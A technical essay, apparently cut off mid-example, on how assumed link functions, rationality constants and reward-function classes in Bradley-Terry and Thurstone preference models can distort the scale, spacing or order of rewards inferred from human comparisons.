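# How fixed assumptions about the form of human preferences bias the values that reward models infer

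## How choices are turned into values, and what is assumed in advance

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number, which should reflect how much people value it. Developers of AI systems fit such functions to records of human choices, then train a system to behave in ways that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is the usual way of getting large language models to answer as people would like. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the method is appealing because a reward is hard to write down by hand. Nobody has a formula for good driving in a busy city, and a system that optimises a slightly wrong formula may exploit its loopholes. Comparisons are much easier to get. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that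 a person who could not put a meaningful number on a paragraph can still say which of two paragraphs is better.

Someone who picks response A over response B reveals little about how much better A is, and may have clicked carelessly. To infer numerical values from choices, the analyst needs a theory of how values produce choices, and has to assume most of that theory before looking at the data. If part of the theory is wrong, the inferred values may be wrong too, in a way that depends on which part it is.

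### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

For a language model, each record contains a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the one they rejected. The standard theory of such choices comes from psychology, and economists call it a random-utility model. It assumes that every option has a fixed value, that a person perceives this value with some random error at the moment of choice, and that they pick whichever option then looks better. If r(A) and r(B) are the values and e(A) and e(B) are the errors, the person picks A when r(A) + e(A) is larger than r(B) + e(B), or equivalently when the gap r(A) − r(B) is larger than e(B) − e(A). The probability of picking A rises from one half when the gap is zero to nearly one when the gap is large.

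The disturbances can represent variation within one person or differences between people. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), had in mind a single observer who judges the same two handwriting specimens differently on different occasions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, instead give each annotator a stable bias, so the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, had already observed that a person with fluctuating tastes and a population with varied but fixed tastes are formally the same model. The formulas therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, which becomes a problem when people disagree about what is good.

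A formula needs a distribution for the disturbances. Thurstone took the normal curve. If all options have equally large disturbances, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / s )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances. The Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, has a different curve:

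P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same account of choice if the disturbances are independent and have Gumbel distributions (lopsided bell curves with a long right tail) of equal spread, because the difference between two such disturbances has a logistic distribution. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect many other derivations in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, and remark that in practice the fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar.

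In both formulas, the probability depends only on the gap in value, through a curve called the link function. Many curves meet the minimum requirements that Kaufmann and colleagues list. The curve must rise with the gap, and the probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B must add up to one, so equal values give each option a probability of one half.

Fitting is then a matter of adjustment. Let F be the link function and let r have adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network that reads the prompt and the response. The developer looks for the parameters that make the following loss as small as possible:

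loss = − average over all comparisons of log F( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

This is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a candidate reward function scores the preferred response 1.10 higher than the other. The logistic curve turns that gap into a probability of 75%, and the comparison adds 0.29 to the loss. If the function scored the preferred response 1.10 lower, the probability would be 25% and the comparison would add 1.39. Minimizing the total loss over many thousands of comparisons moves the function's scores towards agreement with the annotators' choices.

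### Behaviour with many options, and over time

People reveal what they value in other ways than by comparing two texts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a whole range of behaviour as choice from a set of options, with one formula for all of it:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β r(c′))

Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, and they call β the rationality constant. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is again the Bradley-Terry model. On this view, someone who demonstrates a route to a robot has chosen it from all the available routes, and someone who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it continue.

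An action often matters for what it leads to. For behaviour that unfolds over time, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version in which a person in situation s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). The quantity Q adds up the present and the future:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

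The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards, and the value of a situation is (1/β) log of the sum of exp(β Q) over the actions available in it. Economists and computer scientists arrived at these equations separately and interpret them differently. Economists assume that the person optimises perfectly and that the apparent randomness comes from motives the observer cannot see. Computer scientists get the same probabilities by adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the person's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning infers r from observed behaviour.

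The Boltzmann formula keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is on offer, a restriction that shows up only when people choose from more than two options. McFadden gives the example of people who are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle and are then offered a second bicycle in another colour. One would expect half of them still to take the pony, but the formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

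This theory developed over a century. Thurstone published the normal-curve version in 1927, for judgements of qualities such as the heaviness of weights and the quality of handwriting. A year later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues recount that the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the many-option form in 1959 from an axiom about constant odds. Jacob Marschak brought both approaches into economics, and Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) made them usable for data on real decisions. In Access Magazine, McFadden credits Thurstone, Marschak and Luce with the earlier work on which his own was based. John Rust extended the approach to decisions over time in 1987, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced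 inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on pairwise human preferences in 2017, and by 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues had described the now-familiar method for training language models. Rawat notes that its loss function is the one economists use in the binary logit model.

### Four things fixed in advance

The analyst normally fixes the link function, the rationality constant, the class of reward functions and any prior before any choices come in.

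The logistic link function is popular largely because it gives simple expressions for the probabilities and for the gradients that training needs. Thurstone instead defended the normal curve by defining the psychological scale as the spacing of the stimuli that makes the disturbances normal, and by arguing that only one shape of disturbance could give consistent results from stimulus to stimulus. He also suggested that researchers try alternatives, such as a triangular shape. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues modified the logistic curve by assuming, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, that an annotator follows it in 90% of cases and answers at random in the rest. This allowance for carelessness limits the predicted choice share to 95%, however large the gap in value.

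Reward models for language usually omit the rationality constant β, which amounts to setting it to 1. Comparisons alone cannot correct this setting, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. To estimate β, the analyst needs a calibration reward, meaning some options whose value is already known.

The class of reward functions affects both how a reward model generalises from comparisons and which preferences it can represent. In a public chatbot ranking of the kind Sun and colleagues describe, with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, each model takes part in about 26,000 comparisons on average, so it can be given its own separate score. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own unrestricted score, the loss would keep falling as the winner's score rose and the loser's fell,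 and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The remedy is to restrict r, for instance to a weighted sum of measured features or to a neural network applied to a numerical summary of the text, so that evidence about one response carries over to similar ones. This restriction also excludes some preferences. A weighted sum cannot represent two qualities that are good only in combination, and a function of the prompt and response alone cannot represent differences between the people judging.

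That leaves the prior. Jeon and colleagues write the inference from a choice to a reward function as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(r given the choice) is proportional to P(the choice given r) × P(r)

The last factor, P(r), is how plausible each reward function was before anyone made a choice. Many researchers leave it out and compute only the maximum-likelihood answer, because the full calculation often takes too much computation. A prior can also describe how values vary between people. McFadden discusses models in which the weight a person puts on each attribute of an option comes from a normal distribution across the population. When someone has made only a few choices, most of what the analyst believes about that person's values comes from this distribution.

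Only P(r), or its counterpart for people, is a prior in the strict Bayesian sense of a probability distribution over the unknowns before the data are seen. It is a parametric prior if a few numbers, such as a mean and a variance, describe it. The link function and the rationality constant belong to the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that gives the probability of a choice for given values. The class of reward functions determines which candidates the prior can cover. These three can be called priors in the looser sense of any form assumed beforehand, but they behave differently as evidence accumulates. Enough informative choices will normally overwhelm a strict prior that gave the truth some chance, but they will not correct a wrong link function. If the assumed model doesn't match the process that produced the choices, it is misspecified, and more data of the same kind only makes the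 analyst surer of the answer it gives.

### What choices can identify under a correct model

Even if all these assumptions are right and the supply of comparisons is endless, the comparisons don't fully determine the reward function. Adding 10 to the value of every option doesn't change the differences between values, and therefore doesn't change the choices, so the zero point is arbitrary. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, and the class of reward functions doesn't constrain how values for different prompts relate, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point.

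Preferences between actions within each situation do not determine how actions compare across situations. In Rawat's example, an owner can keep or replace an engine. At low mileage the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing; at high mileage they are 0.2 and −0.5. A second reward function gives 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. Both functions imply exactly the same preferences, because in each one keeping beats replacing by 1.5 at low mileage and by 0.7 at high mileage. But keeping a low-mileage engine is far better than keeping a high-mileage one under the true rewards, and slightly worse under the second function.

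The unit of measurement is arbitrary too. Thurstone used the value of one specimen as the origin of his scale and the spread of its disturbances as the unit. Modern reward models set the unit implicitly. With the standard logistic curve, a reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better option 73% of the time. If two annotators care equally about the options but one judges more consistently, that annotator's choices will therefore produce larger reward differences. Choices identify the reward only up to an added constant, and the assumed amount of noise sets its scale.

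An analyst can infer less from behaviour over time, because the observed probabilities determine differences in Q, and many reward functions produce the same differences. Rawat and Rust give the general method for constructing such functions. For any function h of the situation, one can add to the reward of each action the discounted expected h of the next situation minus the h of the present one. An action that leads towards a situation with a high h then gets a bonus, but an equivalent amount is deducted when the person leaves that situation, so behaviour does not change. If actions start to have different consequences, however, the original and altered reward functions can predict different behaviour, and the analyst cannot tell from the old data which prediction to trust. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every situation, an assumption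 that Rawat and Rust call far from innocuous. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments also helps, and can identify the reward up to a constant.

### Errors of scale, spacing and order

Since the zero point and the unit are conventions, a reward model's accuracy depends on the order and relative spacing of its values. If people value three options at 0, 1 and 3, a reward model that returns 5, 6 and 8 has no error that matters here. Returning 0, 2 and 6 is a scale error, because every difference is multiplied by the same positive constant. Returning 0, 2 and 3 is a spacing error, because the ranking is right but the middle option has moved from a third of the way up to two thirds. Returning 0, 3 and 1 is an order error, because an option that people value less now ranks above one they value more.

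A spacing error can lead to bad decisions even when the ranking is correct. On the true values, an even gamble between the worst and best options is worth 1.5, which beats the middle option at 1. With the values 0, 2 and 3, the gamble is still worth 1.5 but the middle option is worth 2, so a system that maximises expected reward will choose the middle option. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number never reverses such a decision, and a developer who optimises the reward can often compensate for the change in scale by adjusting another setting.

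The mildest wrong assumption is a wrong rationality constant, β, which may change only the scale of the inferred values. If an analyst sets β to 1 for people whose true β is 2, and no prior influences the estimate, every inferred difference in value is twice as large as it should be. But the error is limited to scale only if β is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If people choose consistently on some questions and erratically on others, no single factor describes the error.

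The link function is less straightforward, as a small calculation shows. In this example, people compare each of three options with the same baseline very many times, and choose the options over it 75%, 90% and 99% of the time. Inverting the logistic and the normal curve converts these shares into differences in reward. The normal curve has a standard deviation s of 1, and the last column rescales its results to match the logistic result at 75%.

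| Share choosing the option over the baseline | Difference, logistic curve | Difference, normal curve | Normal curve, stretched to agree at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 3.79 |

Both curves rank the three options the same way, as any two rising curves must when every option is compared with the same baseline. They also nearly agree about the spacing between 75% and 90%. The 90% option is 2.0 times as far above the baseline as the 75% option under the logistic curve and 1.9 times as far under the normal curve, so an analyst who picked the wrong curve would have made little more than a scale error. The curves disagree more at 99%, where the ratio is 4.2 under the logistic curve and 3.4 under the normal curve. If the normal curve were the true one, the logistic model would place the most popular option about a fifth too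 far above the baseline, even after its scale was adjusted to match the normal curve at 75%.

The curves differ most for shares near 0% or 100%, where the data provide the least evidence about the size of the difference in value. Thurstone advised against giving a share of 99% the same weight as one of 55%. In a hundred comparisons, one changed vote that lowers the share from 99% to 98% reduces the logistic difference from 4.60 to 3.89, whereas a changed vote at 75% moves the difference by only 0.05.

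## The view that a wrong functional form changes only the scale of the values

The logistic and normal curves usually fit comparisons about equally well, so the choice between them can look unimportant. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a software paper, gives their nearly identical estimates as one reason for offering only the Bradley-Terry family. In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Cramer (2005) says he knows of no rational justification for assuming logistic noise, and argues that such arbitrary conventions should not materially affect the results. On this view, a developer who picks the wrong curve changes only the unit of the inferred values, which was a convention anyway. A theorem supports this view for rewards that are linear in known features, under conditions exact enough to check.

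### Why a linear reward can survive the wrong curve

Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of measured features, such as its accuracy, length and politeness. For a pair of responses, let d be the list of feature differences and w the list of true weights. The true reward difference is w·d, the sum of each feature difference times its weight. People pick the first response with probability G(w·d). The analyst doesn't know the curve G, assumes another curve F (usually the logistic one), and chooses the weights v that minimize the average loss.

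Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications*, found conditions under which fitting the wrong curve changes only the scale of the weights. Under these conditions, the fitted weights converge to the true weights times a single constant as the data grow. If politeness really counts for half as much as accuracy, it also counts for half as much in the fitted reward. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), proved a general version that allows G to be any curve.

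The proof is short. Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, write it out while extending the result to repeated measurements on the same people. Let u be the true reward difference w·d, let z be the recorded choice, and let L(t, z) be the loss when the model predicts a reward difference of t. Assume that among pairs with the same u, the average of v·d is proportional to u. It then equals c·u, for some number c that may depend on v. For any candidate weights v,

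average of L(v·d, z)

= average over u and z of [ the average of L(v·d, z) among pairs with that u and z ]

≥ average over u and z of L( the average of v·d among pairs with that u and z, z )

= average of L(c·u, z)

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. Imagine two pairs with the same true difference, for which the candidate weights predict differences of 0 and 2. If people chose the first response in both pairs, the average logistic loss is 0.41, and predicting 1 for both lowers it to 0.31. If people chose the second response in both, the same change lowers the loss from 1.41 to 1.31. Whichever way people chose, predictions that vary among pairs with the same true difference give a higher loss than predicting their average for every pair.

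So for any weights the analyst might try, some multiple of w fits at least as well. If the loss is strictly convex and no features are redundant, any best fit must be a multiple of w. If people also pick the more valuable response more than half the time, a small step from zero weights in the direction of w lowers the logistic loss. The multiple is therefore positive, and the fitted reward can't reverse the ranking of responses.

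Even fitting a straight line, which as a model of choice would predict probabilities below 0 and above 1, can recover the direction of the weights. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) covers the case where the true curve is monotone and the features have a suitably symmetric distribution. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) shows that with normally distributed features, the result holds for any true curve whose output is correlated with the weighted sum.

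### What the conditions require of comparisons

The proof of the guarantee needs a convex loss because it uses Jensen's inequality. The losses for the logistic and normal curves are both convex in the predicted reward difference. But Christiano and colleagues modified their curve to allow for careless answers, and the resulting loss levels off at about 3.0 however badly the model mispredicts a choice. A loss that levels off this way is not convex, so a developer who adds this allowance loses the guarantee.

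Li and Duan also require the average loss to have a proper minimum. The loss has none if the annotators never contradict some weighted sum of the features, because the best-fitting weights are then infinite. This can easily happen when features outnumber comparisons.

The last line of the proof assumes that choices depend on the features only through the true reward difference, u. Once u is known, the choice gives no further information about d, so the average of v·d is the same whichever response people picked. Annotators who judge code carefully and poetry carelessly violate this assumption, as do annotators who weight the same features differently from one another.

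The most demanding condition is that v·d must be proportional to u, on average, for every candidate v. For example, the average politeness gap among pairs of responses with a true reward difference of 2 must be twice the average gap among pairs with a difference of 1, and the same must hold for every other feature. Normally distributed feature differences satisfy this condition exactly, as does the wider class of elliptical distributions, whose surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids.

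Shuffling the two responses in each comparison at random satisfies part of this condition. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that it makes every average feature difference zero. It also makes d and −d equally likely, so the average politeness gap at a reward difference of −1 is exactly minus the gap at +1. The relation therefore passes through the origin, but shuffling does not make it a straight line. If the features of each response came independently from the same normal distribution, their differences would be normal and the condition would hold. However, text features are often not normally distributed. For example, a response either refuses a request or doesn't, so the refusal difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it cannot keep growing in proportion to the reward difference.

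A simulation by Park and Weisberg gives some idea of how large the error can be when the condition fails. They generated data from a quadratic curve, fitted a straight line, and measured the angle between the true and fitted weights over 20 fits. With normal features, the angle was small. With exponentially distributed features, which are heavily skewed, it stayed small for true weights of (1, 1), because symmetry between the two features makes the condition hold in that case. For true weights of (1, −1), the average angle was 26 degrees, enough to make one of two equally important features look almost three times as important as the other. Reward models with a slightly wrong link function should do better than this, because a logistic curve is much closer to a normal one than a straight line is to a quadratic. Park and Weisberg expect the condition to hold at least approximately in many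 problems. Ruud was less hopeful. Cramer quotes him conceding that the result rests on an assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable".

For neural networks the position is worse. The proof needs a loss that is convex in the predicted reward difference, not in the network's parameters, so a nonlinear reward is not ruled out from the start. But the proportionality has to hold for every reward function the network could represent. One candidate might return the cube of the true reward. If the true rewards of responses are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance s², the average difference in cubed reward among pairs with true difference u is

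(3/2) s² u + u³/4

and this is not proportional to u. A flexible network is free to stretch some parts of its reward scale and compress others to make up for a wrong curve, and the theorem gives no protection against that. It does apply to a model that fits only a linear layer on top of a fixed numerical summary of the text, if the summaries are distributed in the right way.

### Omitted features and misshapen noise

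A reward model with the right curve can still leave out something people care about. Cramer retraces a derivation, first published by Yatchew and Griliches in 1985, of what this does to the other weights. Suppose a person picks the first option when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + e > 0

where x₁ and x₂ are feature differences that vary independently of each other and e is noise with variance σ². If the analyst leaves out x₂, its contribution becomes part of the noise, and the variance of the noise rises to σ² + ω², where ω² is w₂² times the variance of x₂. The logistic model fixes the standard deviation of the noise at about 1.81 by convention, and bringing the enlarged noise back to that figure shrinks w₁ by the factor

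σ / sqrt(σ² + ω²) = 1 / sqrt(1 + ω²/σ²)

If an omitted feature is independent of all the remaining features and adds as much variance as the original noise, every remaining weight is multiplied by the same factor, 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Cramer checked this by simulation. Two normally distributed features and the noise each contributed a third of the variance, and both true weights were 1. For each variation, Cramer drew 100 samples of 3,000 observations and fitted a logistic model to each sample. Some runs left out one feature, while others kept both but drew the noise from a distribution other than the one the logistic model assumes. Besides the fitted weight, Cramer computed the average effect of a feature, which is the rise in choice probability per unit of the feature, averaged over the sample.

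| Departure from the assumed model | Fitted weight (true weight 1) | Average effect on choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.128 |
| Omitted feature, normal | 0.66 | 0.129 |
| Omitted feature, logistic | 0.68 | 0.131 |
| Omitted feature, binary | 0.61 | 0.121 |
| Omitted feature, t with 6 degrees of freedom | 0.69 | 0.131 |
| Wrong noise, normal | 0.96 | 0.126 |
| Wrong noise, binary | 0.84 | 0.121 |
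| Wrong noise, t with 6 degrees of freedom | 1.03 | 0.130 |

Leaving out a feature reduced the remaining feature's weight by about a third, slightly more than the shrinkage factor predicts. Cramer attributes the difference to the shape of the enlarged noise, which is no longer logistic. But the average effect hardly changed. In the binary case it was 0.121 whether the feature was omitted or included. The wrong noise distribution distorted the weight less than the missing feature did, even in the extreme case where the noise could take only two values.

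Chang (2014), in *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors*, supplies the reason. Li and Duan proved that the constant of proportionality exists without giving a formula for it. Chang derives one for normal features and a broad family of symmetric curves, which includes the logistic and the normal. The formula amounts to this:

fitted weights × average slope of the assumed curve = true weights × average slope of the true curve

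Each side of the equation is an average effect on choice probability, so the fit preserves the average effect and the error appears in the weights. The figure of 0.121 for binary noise is correct, although it is the one figure that looks like a mistake. When the noise takes only the values −1.81 and 1.81, the true average effect in Cramer's design is 0.121, and the misspecified logistic model estimated it accurately. Chang's formula does not cover asymmetric curves, but that matters little for comparisons between two responses, where the curve has to be symmetric.

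These simulations were a favourable case, because Cramer's features were normally distributed and the omitted feature was independent of the one that remained. When the two are correlated, the remaining feature picks up part of the missing one's effect, and its weight may change by any amount. In one of Chang's examples, three features have a weight of 1, a fourth has a weight of −1.5, and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who fits the fourth feature by itself gets a weight of zero, because it picks up 0.5 from each of the other three, which cancels its own −1.5. The same problem can arise in a reward model that takes account of an answer's length but not of whether the answer is well supported.

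Cramer also warns against comparing weights estimated from samples with different amounts of unexplained variation. Rewards inferred from annotators who respond to many things the reward model doesn't measure will be smaller, as they are for inconsistent annotators. This is only a scale error within a group of similar annotators, but it becomes a spacing error once a developer pools rewards from different groups. The error may not matter for other purposes. Cramer mentions an earlier study of bank loans in which the data plainly did not support the logistic model, yet it classified new loans almost as well as a more suitable model.

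### Confidence in the inferred weights

A scale error would be harmless if the analyst knew its size. But Chang's formula contains the true curve, and Scholz and Bürkner (2023) remark in *Posterior Accuracy and Calibration Under Misspecification in Bayesian Generalized Linear Models* that the constant is unknown in practice. An analyst's range of plausible weights therefore surrounds the wrong value, and more data narrows the range around that value.

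In *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, Guggisberg (2018) simulated people who differed in how noisily they chose and fitted a model that gave everyone the same noise. In the mildest version, with two options, an 80% confidence interval for a true weight of −2 contained that weight in 64% of simulations with 100 people, 22% with 500 people, and 9% with 1,000. Robust standard errors, which many researchers use to guard against a wrong model, raised the last figure only to 12%, because they correct the interval's width and the error here is in its centre. Bayesian intervals based on a flat prior would fail in much the same way, since with this much data they nearly coincide with such confidence intervals.

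The misspecified model distorted the spacing of the weights as well as their scale. With 1,000 people and a middling level of unequal noise, it estimated true weights of −2 and 1 as −1.13 and 0.74, so the first weight came out about one and a half times the size of the second instead of twice the size. The signs were right, and Guggisberg proves that a misspecified model recovers the sign of a weight under conditions that are easy to satisfy. When people had varying tastes and chose between two options, the simple wrong model even predicted choice probabilities better than the correct one, presumably because the correct model was harder to estimate. With 1,000 people and the widest variation in taste, the wrong model's typical error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the correct model.

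Whether a feature matters at all doesn't depend on scale, and the fitted model's confidence is more trustworthy on this question. Li and Duan show that standard tests of whether a weight is zero remain valid for elliptical features after an adjustment to the test statistic. Scholz and Bürkner studied a similar question in small samples. They fitted about 1.3 million Bayesian models to simulated data sets of 100 observations, varying both the true and the assumed curve and noise distribution. Because weights from different curves are on different scales, they counted how often a 95% posterior interval excluded zero when the true weight was zero and when it wasn't. For outcomes between two bounds, the choice of curve made little difference, and even plain linear regression had error rates close to those of the best models. For outcomes with only a lower bound, some curves did noticeably worse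 than others.

That is encouraging, but it is evidence about reward models only by analogy. The outcomes were continuous measurements instead of choices. The simulated variables, apart from the outcome and anything computed from it, were normal, which is the case where the theorem predicts good results. And a posterior that is calibrated in Scholz and Bürkner's sense can reliably indicate whether people care about politeness but still be badly wrong about how much.

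### When only the ranking matters

Sun and colleagues defend wrong functional forms on different grounds, arguing that developers don't need most of what a preference model estimates. Developers often generate many responses to a prompt and use a reward model to keep the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the same response with the highest score, so errors of scale and spacing don't affect the choice. The learned reward only has to put every pair of responses in the right order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency.

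Sun and colleagues make a weak assumption about annotators. They assume that the chance of picking the better response starts at one half when two responses are equal in value and rises as the gap between them grows, but they do not specify the shape of the curve. For any pair, annotators then pick the better response more than half the time. A model that correctly predicted the majority choice for every pair would therefore rank all the responses correctly without assuming any link function.

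Real models fall short of that, and the formal guarantee for them is weak. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model's choices differ from the annotators' in at most a share δε of comparisons, with ε below 0.15, the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. Here κ bounds the share of pairs on which annotators are not reliable enough. If annotators make mistakes in 5% of comparisons, even a perfect reward model's choices will differ from theirs in 5% of comparisons. Even with the most favourable ε and δ, the bound then guarantees the correct order for only about 11% of pairs, which is less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The bound is therefore informative only when annotators very rarely make mistakes.

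The experiments are more persuasive. Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry model with a cruder method. They took every response out of its pair, labelled it a winner or a loser, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label. They used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This method drops the assumption that choices depend on the difference between two rewards and estimates only how likely a response is to win against whichever response it happens to be paired with.

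Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 variations of this comparison. These covered six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning), two data sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, between 5,000 and 40,000 annotations, and error rates from 5% to 38%. An existing reward model replaced the annotators and supplied the true values. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the researchers measured how much the picks improved in true value over the base model's responses.

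The classifiers did better overall and at every quantity of annotations, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry model did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed a logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model had exactly the right link function, yet it usually did worse than the classifiers, which did not rely on it. When annotators compared responses to different prompts, the differences in value tended to be larger and the labels more accurate, and the reward models improved substantially. In these conditions, the choice of functional form did not limit the reward models' performance.

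But the experiments did not include a Bradley-Terry model with a wrong link function, and all the simulated annotators shared one set of values. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which simulated preferences followed a linear curve while the learning algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of the algorithms did significantly worse than when the assumption was right, including the standard method of fitting a reward model and then optimising it. One algorithm did better, though it also lost some performance. It still got the direction of each improvement right, and only the size was wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from the order-consistency argument, but it also means that many training methods use the sizes of rewards and perform worse when those sizes are wrong.

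The two defences therefore apply to different uses of a reward model. Kallus shows that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the best attainable behaviour if the developer fixes in advance how far the optimised system may stray from its reference policy (its behaviour before optimisation). An increasing transformation that alters the spacing between rewards may change that behaviour, and is safe only if the developer uses the scores only to rank responses. Even then, the original ranking must be correct, and a reward function that is too simple for people's actual values may rank responses wrongly.

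## The view that a wrong functional form can reverse the order of the values

If rewards are linear and their features have the right kind of distribution, a wrong curve is guaranteed to change only the scale of the inferred values. Outside those conditions, a wrong functional form can make a reward model rank a worse option above a better one. Such errors arise easily when people disagree and one reward function has to represent all of them, but they can also occur when everyone has the same values.

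### Sparse comparisons and the wrong curve

Suppose four responses have true values A = 2.0, B = 1.9, C = 0 and D = −1, and people choose between them according to the normal curve with s = 1. Annotators compare only these pairs, each a very large number of times: A with C, B with D, and C with D. The analyst fits a Bradley-Terry model, which treats the log-odds of each share as the difference in reward.

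| Pair | True difference | Share choosing the first | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over D | 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 97.7% | 3.76 |
| B over D | 2.9 | 99.8% | 6.28 |

With C at 0, the model puts A at 3.76 and D at −1.67. It puts B 6.28 above D, at 4.61, which is well above A. This order is wrong, and even unlimited data would not correct it. With B's true value still at 1.9, A's would have to exceed 2.33 before the model ranked A first.

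The error arises because the log-odds of a normal probability grow faster than the gap in value. Doubling the gap from 1.0 to 2.0 more than doubles the fitted difference, from 1.67 to 3.76, so one long step is fitted as longer than two short steps covering the same distance. The model places A with a single step of 2.0 up from C. It places B with a step of 1.0 down from C to D, then a step of 2.9 up. Converting to log-odds stretches the step of 2.9 much more than the step of 1.0, so B is placed too high.

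Nothing in the data contradicts this result. Four options have three independent differences in value, and the annotators compared only three pairs, so the model can match every share perfectly. A direct comparison of A with B would expose the problem, because the fitted values imply that people would choose B 70% of the time, when they would actually choose it 46% of the time.

If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the fitted model would rank the options correctly. At the best fit, a Bradley-Terry model predicts as many total wins for each option as it had in the data. When every option faces the same opponents equally often, a higher fitted reward always means more predicted wins, so the model ranks the options by how often they won. A wins more often than B because it wins 54% of their direct comparisons and does slightly better against C (97.7% to 97.1%) and D (99.9% to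 99.8%). The fitted values are then 3.83 for A, 3.67 for B, 0 for C and −1.71 for D, with the spacing still a little off. The ranking would also be correct for any other true curve that rises and applies to every pair.

Comparisons of language-model responses are much closer to the sparse case. A response typically appears in only one comparison, and the trained system later has to choose between responses that no annotator compared. A neural network connects these responses through features they share. This link is less direct than a chain of comparisons, but it can produce the same distortion.

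How much this matters depends on how decisive the choices are. If all four true values were half as large, the shares would be 84% for A over C, 93% for B over D and 69% for C over D, and B would still be ahead of A in the inferred values, by 1.73 to 1.67. If the true values were a quarter as large, the shares would be 69%, 77% and 60%, and A would be ahead, by 0.81 to 0.78, because the normal and logistic curves are almost proportional when choices are that uncertain. The two options in the example are also nearly equally good, so picking the wrong one does little harm. The risk is greatest when annotators are almost unanimous on many pairs and long chains of comparisons connect the options, because the distortions can then add up.

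### Options that people judge less reliably

Comparing every pair equally often no longer guarantees the correct order of the inferred values if annotators judge some options less reliably than others. Suppose a technical answer is worth 1.0, a plain answer 0.9 and a poor answer 0. Annotators find the technical answer hard to assess, so the noise in its perceived value has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. They then choose the technical answer over the poor one 69% of the time, the plain answer over the poor one 90% of the time, and the technical answer over the plain one 52% of the time.

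The technical answer is the best and wins a majority of comparisons against each of the other two. But the plain answer has more wins in total, 1.38 per round of comparisons against the technical answer's 1.21, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the plain answer first. Sun and colleagues' assumption that people usually pick the better of two responses holds for every pair here, and a method that followed the majority in each pair would get the order right. The Bradley-Terry model gets the order wrong because it treats unreliable judgement as a small difference in value.

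Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, construct a case where the better option loses even the direct comparison. They rank robot policies (programs that control a robot) by the average share of a task's ten subgoals each completes. The first policy completes every subgoal in 30% of trials and none in the rest, so its average is 0.3. The second completes every subgoal in 70% of trials and none in the rest, so its average is 0.7. The third scores 0.8 or 0.9 equally often, so its average is 0.85.

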